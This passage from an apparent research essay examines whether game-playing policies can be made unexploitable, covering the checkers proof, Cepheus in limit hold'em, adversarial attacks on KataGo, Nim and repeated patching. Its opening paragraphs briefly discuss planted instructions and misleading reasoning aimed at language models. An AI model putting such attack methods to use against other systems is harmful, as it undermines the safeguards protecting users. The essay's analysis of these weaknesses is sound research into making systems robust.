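where x is an input, y the right answer, f the model, L the size of its error and T the set of changes an attacker can make. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers cannot list everything in T beforehand, so they train against known attacks until someone finds another. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that developers may never fully solve the problem of planted instructions.

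Resisting manipulation may also conflict with being useful, because a language model has to learn from documents and accept valid corrections, whereas a Go program never has to take its opponent's advice. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* therefore also tests whether a model can build on helpful steps it didn't produce itself. A model that ignored all outside reasoning would be safe from misleading steps but fail this test. GASP raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems by 4.5 to 11.6 percentage points across all four models, but those problems contain no outside advice for the model to accept or reject.

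## Checkers and limit hold'em, where precomputed strategies leave almost nothing to exploit

By 1996, Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, was stronger than every human player. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports one loss in its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. In each of its rare losses, the opponent left Chinook's library of 60,000 opening positions early and reached a position where good play required looking more than about 25 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Chinook looked at least 19 moves ahead on average, and further only in promising lines.

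Eleven years later, *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw. The proof includes a strategy that never loses with either colour, so an opponent cannot win by steering the game into unusual positions.

### One reply for the program, every move for the opponent

Checkers is weakly solved, which means researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy for each side that achieves it. A strong solution would give the right result for every position that can arise, including those reached only after the program blunders. Connect Four is small enough to solve strongly, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a complete solution stored much like a look-up table.

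A weak solution is enough to make a program unbeatable. The proof has to answer every legal move the opponent can make, but it needs only one good move for the program in each position that can arise, because the program chooses its own moves. Suppose each side makes five moves and always has eight to choose from. There are 8^10 possible games, about 1.07 billion, but a strategy for one side has to cover only 8^5 = 32,768 of them. Schaeffer and Lake say that in the best case a proof explores roughly the square root of the search space.

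The proof starts with Black, who moves first and has seven possible opening moves. To show that Black can at least draw, the researchers picked one of these, from square 9 to square 13, and examined all seven White replies. To show that White can at least draw, they considered all seven openings but needed only one good White reply to each. They therefore know that Black cannot win with the other six openings, but not necessarily whether Black can draw with them.

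Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that their search from the opening examined about 10^14 of them, or one in five million. An opponent can't exploit the positions the proof leaves out, because reaching one would require the program to play a move that its strategy never plays.

### Proving positions that already look won

The researchers worked from both ends of the game. At the end of play, when only one piece is left, the side that owns it has won. Play from a two-piece position either reaches a one-piece position or repeats, which is a draw, so a computer can work out all the two-piece positions, then all the three-piece positions, and so on. They continued up to ten pieces, which gave them exact results for 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. One of the forced wins takes 279 moves.

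A second set of programs searched forward from the opening until play reached this database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly. One program tracked the proof and chose which positions to resolve next, while others, running on an average of about 50 computers, tried to prove a result for each position.

To find the outline of the proof quickly, the researchers first counted a position as won if Chinook estimated a large enough advantage. They built a proof on that assumption, raised the required advantage, and repeated the process until the proof contained no estimates. *Solving Checkers*, an earlier paper by the same group (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues), reports that turning these likely wins and losses into proven ones took the vast majority of the search effort. Human experts would have considered many of the positions decided, but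 the losing side could delay reaching the database by making terrible moves, such as giving away a piece for nothing, and the proof had to deal with all of them.

*Othello is Solved* (2023) reports that many of its calculations went into positions where one side had a clear advantage, and that a proof cannot skip them. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack illustrate why, because it evaluated some lost positions as almost certain wins.

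Storing the whole checkers proof would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the researchers kept only the top of it, about ten million positions, along with the endgame databases. When a game goes past the stored positions, the program searches again, for about two minutes each time, to connect the position to the databases. So even perfect checkers involves some search during play. This search is more trustworthy than KataGo's because its lines end in exact results and the researchers have already run it once for every line in the proof.

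The guarantee depends on the computation being correct. The researchers checked their results for consistency and had independent confirmation of some parts. They also argue that a wrong result 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall verdict of a draw. Such an error could still make the program's strategy exploitable, because an opponent who knew that the program relied on a lost position could steer the game toward it.

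### Regret at every decision in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, so an opponent cannot make a bet that the precomputed strategy doesn't cover, as they could in no-limit poker. The strategy still has to mix its actions in the right proportions, because if the program always replied the same way in a given situation, an opponent could learn what its bets reveal about its cards.

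In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of their 2015 article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe Cepheus, a program that comes very close to solving heads-up limit hold'em. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, each defined by a player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Merging points that are equivalent by symmetry leaves 1.38 × 10^13.

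They computed the strategy with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play method behind the no-limit blueprints. It keeps a running total of each action's regret at every decision point. Each pass through the game adds

q · [u(a) − u(σ)]

to the total R(a) for action a. Here u(a) is what the player would win on average by choosing a and then following the current strategy, u(σ) is the average from following the current strategy throughout, and q is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this point. The next pass plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are 0, 3 and 1, the program calls 75% of the time and raises 25%.

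The probability q leaves out the player's own choices, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. This keeps parts of the game from dropping out of training, as they can in AlphaZero's self-play. Even if the current strategy never raises with a certain hand, the algorithm still calculates what would happen after a raise and improves the decisions that follow.

The opponent's regrets also expose the program's bad responses to bets the opponent never makes. If the program would respond badly to a certain bet, the regret of the copy playing as the opponent for not making that bet grows until it starts to bet, and the program's response then improves. In Go, when two copies of KataGo both evaluate a ring as safe, no such calculation shows that attacking it would have worked.

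Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which goes through the entire game on every pass and resets negative regret totals to zero. In the ordinary method, an action with a total of −50 has to make up those 50 points before the program tries it again, while CFR+ lets the program try it as soon as it shows positive regret.

Each pass took 61 minutes on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The researchers ran 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, which would have taken a single core about 900 years. The strategy and regrets would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, and the computation used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

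Other researchers later found a gap in the proof that CFR+ works, and gave an example in which both players have zero regret but remain highly exploitable. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes the gap and supplies a corrected link between regret and exploitability. The result for Cepheus never depended on the faulty proof, because Bowling and colleagues calculated the best response to the finished strategy over the whole game. They found that this response wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

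### How many hands a perfect opponent would need

Even an opponent who played this best response without a single mistake would need an enormous number of hands to show a profit. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over n hands has a standard deviation of 5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, the expected profit stands out from luck once it is 1.64 times as large:

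n = (1.64 · 5 / 0.000986)² ≈ 69 million hands.

At 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day, this would take about 79 years, and the opponent's actual winnings would still pass the test only half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 95% would take about 277 million hands, or 316 years.

Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if 70 years of play, about 61 million hands, would not be enough to distinguish the computed strategy from a perfect one. Cepheus is still exploitable, but it falls just within the resulting limit of about 1.05 mbb per hand.

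Earlier programs were far more exploitable than their results suggested. The table compares, in mbb per hand, what a best response wins against each program with what Cepheus won against it over two million hands.

| Program | Best response wins | Cepheus won |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

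Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than Polaris did, although it was almost twice as exploitable. Cepheus plays almost perfectly but doesn't target its opponent's errors, so a program's losses to it are only a small part of what an exploiter could win.

### Opening books for 9-by-9 Go

Both guarantees depend on accounting for every strategy an opponent could use. The checkers proof includes a reply to every legal move an opponent could make, and the best-response calculation covers all of limit hold'em. By contrast, the adversaries that researchers trained against KataGo could only sample the possible strategies.

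Researchers can make such a complete check only when a game is small enough and its rules determine every result exactly. Small details of the rules matter. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), the rule against repeating an earlier board position changes the result of perfect play on a 4-by-7 Go board and invalidates the standard methods for solving games.

Nobody has completed such a check for 9-by-9 Go. David Wu has used KataGo to build large opening books, which are trees of moves with an evaluation of each position. According to the KataGo website, the program searches a position for its preferred move, adds that move to the book, and then searches again with the move banned. This forces it to search moves that it would otherwise barely examine, which corrects many blind spots. At the edge of the book, however, the evaluations still depend on KataGo's network and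 a limited search.

Wu used the same approach to build a book for the 7-by-7 board, and its main lines hardly changed as it grew to 50 times its earlier size. He suspects that a program that followed the book and then used a powerful search might be close to unbeatable, but he has no proof. The history of 7-by-7 Go gives some reason for caution. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) reports that analysts believed for decades that perfect play under Japanese rules gave Black a nine-point win. In 2020, players using KataGo found a White move that the analysts had missed, and Black's likely margin fell to eight.

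The 9-by-9 books are much less certain. Wu made them about 70% larger in February 2026 and describes the changes in *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026). Most opening lines KataGo had evaluated as draws stayed draws, and he knew of no major line that the larger books had refuted. But the evaluations of some less favoured moves changed substantially. Some moves that had looked nearly as good as the main ones turned out worse, while at least one improved. Deeper in the tree, some positions flipped between winning and losing.

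These errors matter little to someone who wants a good opening, but an opponent can deliberately play an inferior move to exploit a wrong reply in the book. Stable main lines are therefore weak evidence that a program following the book would be safe.

Earlier KataGo networks rated the 3-4 point, three lines from one edge and four from another, as a playable first move for Black. According to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, an earlier attempt at a book also found nothing wrong with the move, even after hundreds of millions of visits. Wu then trained a network specifically for 9-by-9 Go, using games from many different starting positions. It suggested a White reply that appears to win, although this is far from certain, according to the website.

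## Whether adversarial pressure guarantees novel situations

To exploit an amortized policy, an opponent must reach states that training missed, and the policy must make mistakes there. A large game has far more states than training can cover, so an opponent can easily reach new ones. But a policy can still play perfectly in states that nobody has ever seen.

### Counting the lines an opponent can force

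A game that lasts four turns, two for each player, with three legal moves at every turn, has 3^4 = 81 possible lines (complete sequences of moves). If one player is a frozen policy that always makes the same move in the same position, the opponent can predict every reply. The opponent chooses twice among three moves, so it can force any of 3^2 = 9 lines. If the policy trains by playing itself and never tries a random move, its training covers only one line.

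An attacker can't use the other 72 lines, because each requires the policy to make a move it never makes. The proof that checkers is a draw leaves out most of the game's positions for the same reason.

Random moves during training widen the coverage. Suppose the program has a 10% chance at every turn of picking one of the three moves at random. The probability of one particular unusual move is 0.1/3, or 1/30. Of the nine lines the opponent can force, four need one unusual move and four need two. Two particular unusual moves occur together in about one game in 900, and the exact line is slightly rarer because the other side must also stick to its usual moves. A million training games would still contain that line almost a thousand times, which is probably enough to learn from.

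In a longer game, ten particular unusual moves occur together with probability (1/30)^10, or about twice in 10^15 games. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. But this calculation underestimates the chance that training covered a weakness if many lines lead to it. If a billion different sequences of ten moves worked equally well, about two training games in a million would contain one of them.

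Training cannot cover every exact position in Go. At 400 positions a game, 57 million games contain about 23 billion positions. An opponent moving first on a 19-by-19 board has 361 choices for its first stone and 351 for its sixth. Ignoring early captures, and dividing by the 720 orders in which the same six stones could be placed, gives at least 2.8 trillion different positions that the opponent can force against a deterministic program. Counting rotations and reflections of a position as the same position still leaves about 350 billion.

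An opponent can reach a position absent from KataGo's training record within six moves. But this novelty means little, since the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues encountered new positions in nearly every game and still played at grandmaster level. It is more useful to compare how often a state occurs in training with how often an opponent can produce it.

### A bound on errors in rare states

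Let d_train(s) be the probability that a training game reaches state s at a given turn, and d_opp(s) the same probability in games against some opponent. Let e(s) be the size of the policy's error in that state, and let C be the largest value of d_opp(s) / d_train(s) over all states. Then

Σ d_opp(s) · e(s) ≤ C · Σ d_train(s) · e(s).

No state comes up more than C times as often against the opponent as it did in training, so the policy's average error against the opponent is at most C times its average error in training.

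Suppose the average training error is 0.001 and the worst possible error is 1, such as turning a certain win into a certain loss. If C is 100, the average error against the opponent is at most 0.1. If C is 10,000, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. If the opponent can reach a state that training never visited, C is infinite.

A policy with a low average error in training can still do very badly against an opponent. Suppose its error is 1, the worst possible, in a state that training reaches once in 10,000 games, and 0 everywhere else. Its average training error is only 0.0001, but an opponent who reaches that state in every game raises the average to 1.

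KataGo's rings show how large the ratio can be. Wu estimated that the relevant kind of ring occurs in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. If training games are similar, an adversary that builds such a ring in almost every game makes these rings about a thousand times as common as in training. The bound is then useful only if the average training error is well below 0.001. In the example with ten unusual moves, C is about 6 × 10^14.

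A policy can be strong even when C is large, because the bound allows for the worst possible errors in rare states, and a policy that generalizes well may make no such errors.

### Why recorded games between strong players are not enough

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied what data a learner needs when it has only a fixed set of recorded games. Without an opponent, the records need only cover the best policy, because the learner can be cautious and avoid actions it has little data about. When the learner faces an opponent, it also needs to know what else the opponent could do.

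The paper proves this with a one-turn game in which both players choose at the same time. The table gives the payoff to the first player, which the second player tries to keep low.

| First player's choice | Second player chooses b1 | Second player chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a2 | Never recorded | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, perfect play is a1 against b1, and the first player gets 0.25. If it is 1, perfect play is a2 against b2, and the first player gets 0.75. The records include the perfect pair in either case, but the learner can't tell which pair is perfect, no matter how many more games of the same kind it gets.

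If the missing payoff is 1, a first player who always chooses a1 gets 0.50 less than perfect play guarantees, and if it is 0, one who always chooses a2 gets 0.25 less. Choosing each half the time is safest, because it limits the shortfall to 0.125 in both cases. The second player has the same problem. Cui and Du prove that, whatever strategies a learner picks for the two players, the best responses to them gain a total of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games.

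The records therefore have to cover every one-sided deviation, meaning everything that can happen when either player follows a perfect strategy and the other does anything at all. Cui and Du show that no weaker version of this condition is enough, even in games where the players take turns.

One-sided deviations are still far fewer than all possible games. In the four-turn example, if perfect play is deterministic, each player's deviations produce nine lines, one of which is shared, so the records must include 17 of the 81. Cui and Du also give an algorithm that learns successfully from such records. Its error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of games and C now covers only one-sided deviations, apart from factors for the size of the game. If a deviation is 10,000 times as rare in the records, the same guarantee can require 10,000 times as many games.

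The theorem does not show that KataGo had to be exploitable. It assumes that the learner can't use data about one state to learn about another and can't generate new games. KataGo can do both, and it knows the rules. The theorem is more relevant to learning from human games, because games between strong players rarely contain examples of how to punish a terrible move.

### A short rule for states nobody has seen

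Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. This is persuasive for Go, but perfect play can be tractable even in games with a huge number of states, such as Nim.

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and looks for a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

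For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves zero, two, two and four, so this move wins.

The rule works because each move changes exactly one heap. If every column has an even number of 1s, any move makes at least one column odd. If some column is odd, a player can always make them all even with one move. Every column is even when the table is empty, so the player who keeps making them all even takes the last token.

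With a hundred heaps of up to a billion tokens each, Nim has about 10^900 positions, far more than Go. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of them, but an amortized policy that had learned the rule for optimal play would play perfectly in the rest, and no opponent could exploit it.

A policy may not even need the rule to win. *Impartial Games*, by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, describes a Nim board with one heap of two tokens and many heaps of one. If there are a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by taking the heap of two. Every legal move after that removes one token, so neither player can make a mistake. The opponent can steer the game into an enormous number of unfamiliar positions by choosing which heaps to remove, but a policy that had memorized only the first move would win in all of them.

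The argument from intractability therefore works only for a game where no short calculation finds good moves and an opponent can reach the resulting errors. Zhou and Riis mention two related games, Node Kayles and Geography, that computer scientists have proved to be PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly rules out a fast method that works on every board. These proofs concern boards of unlimited size, so they establish nothing about a program for one fixed board. The best evidence of weak spots in 19-by-19 Go programs comes from researchers who found them.

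There were also theoretical reasons to expect fewer such situations. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy nobody can exploit, and that other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat are a clear exception.

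### Why self-play struggles to find the rule

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, whose starting sizes were 1, 3, 5 and so on. They then used the exact rule to check how often the value network correctly identified the winner.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
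| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, no better than guessing |

The policy network also did barely better than chance with seven heaps. The program still improved for a while against its own earlier versions, so its rising rating did not mean it had learned to play Nim.

The difficulty is parity, meaning whether a total is odd or even. If one digit in a column is hidden, the others give no information about the column's parity. But in chess or Go, part of the board usually indicates who is ahead, so a network can start with a rough judgement and refine it. Self-play also makes learning harder, because early in training the program often loses positions it should win, so the network learns from the wrong results.

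Search did not always help. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven tokens from the heap of nine. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. The search examined more than four million continuations, but by calculation only about nine of them began with the winning move. The value network correctly rated taking eight as bad, so it presumably misrated the position after the winning move.

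Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether self-play itself was at fault. In the first, they replaced the five-heap networks with tables that store a separate answer for each position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network, though the value table did little better than the value network. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take tokens only from certain heaps. Under these rules, the best plan is to take one token at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

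Parity therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for the recurrent network they used. They did not try every design, and they say their results do not prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

Chomp allows a similar comparison between boards with and without a simple winning strategy. Players take turns picking a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can leave an L with two equal arms and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* reports that in test games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, an AlphaZero-style program found a winning move whenever one existed. On 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, where copying fails, it erred in all 60 test games on each board, starting with the first move.

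The researchers then added moves from an exact solver to the training. On the 10-by-11 board, the program now played all 60 games against itself without an error, but it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions produced by random play. An opponent that could reach the positions it still got wrong might be able to exploit those errors. On the 9-by-10 board, the program trained by the same method got all 34 random positions right, but only 34 of its full games were free of errors. With samples this small, it is hard to say how the two kinds of test are related.

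Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that networks given only the current position cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if they have a fixed number of layers and their weights and thresholds are limited to a fixed range. Less restricted networks can compute parity, so the proof does not explain why parity is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

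One way around the limit is to show the network the previous position too. Suppose a player leaves balanced heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. In binary, 111 becomes 100, so the last two columns change. The player only needs to change the same two columns again, here by taking the whole heap of 3 (011 in binary). In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million worked examples, a network that saw both positions learned to restore the balance, while one that saw only the current position did poorly.

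This shortcut works only if the previous position was balanced. If the game starts from an arbitrary position, or the policy makes one mistake, the change from the last position is no longer enough to find a winning move. Riis also describes a network that reads the heaps one by one and keeps a running total for each column. This works from any position, but the number of steps grows with the number of heaps, so the network has to do some of the computing when it chooses a move. Riis did not test whether a network would learn either method through self-play.

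### How much a chosen state can cost

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, estimates the cost of an error in a state as

ρ · δ,

where ρ is the probability of reaching the state and δ is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. Adding up these products over several states gives only a rough total, because a change in one state can affect what happens later.

In ordinary games, a serious mistake in a rare state matters little because ρ is small, but an opponent who can steer play towards that state makes ρ much larger. A policy that has learned the rule for Nim has δ = 0 in every state, so an opponent gains nothing by steering.

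Kujur's own attack works on δ. The attacker deletes one of the victim's legal actions in certain states, which no Go player can do, and this may force the victim to choose a worse one. The attack does not steer the victim into unfamiliar states.

In Leduc hold'em, a victim that won 0.05 per hand without interference lost 2.32 per hand when a trained attacker chose which states to attack. It lost 1.03 per hand when the attack covered the same number of randomly chosen states, about 65 on average. Measured from the 0.05 baseline, the victim's results fell roughly 2.2 times as far when the attacker chose the states.

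Kujur attributes the gap between the two attacks to the choice of states, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. In related tests, the victim met only 70 to 74 states in total, so the two attacks must have covered mostly the same ones. Much of the gap may come from which actions the trained attacker deleted.

A test in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, gives a clearer comparison. When the attack could affect only one of the victim's six states, the victim lost 0.19 per hand to the trained attacker and nothing measurable when the state was chosen at random. But when the attack could affect four states, the random attack did more damage than the trained one. So picking the right states can matter a great deal, but a trained attacker does not always find them.

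Further training did not help Kujur's Leduc victim. It lost 0.58 per hand when the attack began only after training, and 2.65 when it kept training under attack. Its opponent was learning too, and training could not restore the deleted actions. But retraining can teach KataGo to play the move that saves a ring, because that move is still legal.

### What an opponent needs in practice

An opponent who could compute a best response would gain on average against any policy that falls short of perfect play. In that sense the guarantee holds, but almost by definition. Actual opponents have limited control over the game, limited information and limited computing power, and any of these limits can prevent an exploit.

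A Go player makes half of the moves, and so has a great deal of influence over which positions arise. Chance can reduce that influence, and so can a victim that varies its play. Suppose a weakness requires one exact sequence of ten replies, and the victim chooses each reply at random from two equally good moves. The opponent gets that sequence in only one game out of 2^10 = 1,024. Varying the replies gives little protection if many sequences lead to the weakness, as they do with KataGo's rings.

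The opponent also needs a reason to look for errors instead of playing well. KataGo's users went years without exploiting its mistakes with ring-shaped groups, presumably because most of them wanted to learn good Go. A good player has little reason to give up most of the board for a trap that a beginner would notice. A long record of normal use is therefore weak evidence that a policy would withstand a deliberate attack. In a cooperative game, the other player may have no reason to look for errors, though accidents can still produce unfamiliar states.

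Access to the victim matters because the opponent has to learn which errors it makes. Wang and colleagues' adversary practised only against KataGo and rarely beat other Go programs. A human expert who understood the attack did much better against Leela Zero. Keeping a program private therefore gives less protection once someone has published a weakness in a similar program.

The amount of computation an opponent needs depends on how well the weakness is hidden. With three choices at each of ten turns, there are only 3^10 = 59,049 sequences to test against a deterministic victim, and a computer could try them all. With 200 choices at each turn, there are about 10^23. An adversary can search that many only if it can learn from failed attempts whether it is getting closer. The Go adversaries could learn this from playing weaker versions of KataGo and even from games they lost. A victim might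 have a weakness that gives no such clues, and an opponent could then use an enormous amount of computation without finding it.

An attack also takes time to develop, so a victim that stays the same is easier to exploit. A victim that learns between games can close a gap before an opponent exploits it much, as Libratus did overnight during its poker match. Whether such repairs eventually leave nothing to exploit depends on how many gaps there are and how much fixing one helps to fix the others.

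### How many rounds of patching a game can require

The double oracle algorithm is a formal version of repeated patching. Each player keeps a list of strategies. In every round, the algorithm finds the best way for each player to mix the strategies on its list, computes a best response to each mixture, and adds these responses to the lists. It stops when no best response gains more than a chosen margin.

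The double oracle algorithm always terminates in a finite game. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report that it usually reaches strong play in only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games, but they prove that some games take vastly more.

In one of their examples, two players each pick a whole number without seeing the other's choice. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. Perfect play is to pick the largest number allowed. But if the lists contain numbers up to 10, the best response is never more than 11, since 11 beats everything on the lists and earns two points against 10. Each round therefore raises the largest number by at most one.

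The players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a game with 20 digits has only a few dozen states but allows 1,048,576 numbers. If both players start from a random number, the larger of the two is on average about two thirds of the way up. The algorithm then needs at least 350,000 rounds on average to reach the top, and every extra digit doubles this. Until then, the next number up still wins at least a point against the latest strategy.

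The patches take so long because each one answers only the latest attack. Anyone who noticed that larger numbers always win could find the solution immediately. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when training on one kind of ring left the program vulnerable to a slightly different one, though nobody knows whether Go has a long chain of weaknesses like this.

Zhang and Sandholm do not claim that patching is hopeless in general. The number game depends on the players not seeing each other's choices. For games closer to Go, where both players see everything and no two lines lead to the same state, the proof assumes that the algorithm breaks ties in the least helpful way. The proof fails if the algorithm adds a response only when it brings a real gain. Other versions of the algorithm are guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree, but Go's tree is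 so large that this guarantee has little practical use.

Repeated patching changes the economics of amortization. Suppose training costs F, each later decision costs c, and the policy makes n decisions. The average cost per decision is F/n + c, which gets closer to c the longer the policy is in use. If opponents force a repair costing R after every m decisions, the average becomes

F/n + R/m + c.

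Training compute per decision still shrinks as n grows, but repair compute per decision does not. Suppose a method that works out every decision from scratch uses d units of compute each time, and one repair uses as much compute as a million such decisions. If the policy needs a repair every ten million decisions, repairs add only 0.1d to each decision, and amortization may still use much less compute overall. If it needs one every 100,000 decisions, repairs add 10d, and working out each decision from scratch would use less.

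R has to include both the search for weaknesses and the retraining, and in the experiments on KataGo, finding weaknesses used far more computing than retraining. Losses before each repair are in addition to R. Computing during play is a real alternative only if it doesn't depend on the same faulty evaluations. Safe re-solving in poker meets this condition fairly well. KataGo's search during play doesn't, so using more computing on each move is not a full substitute for fixing its network.
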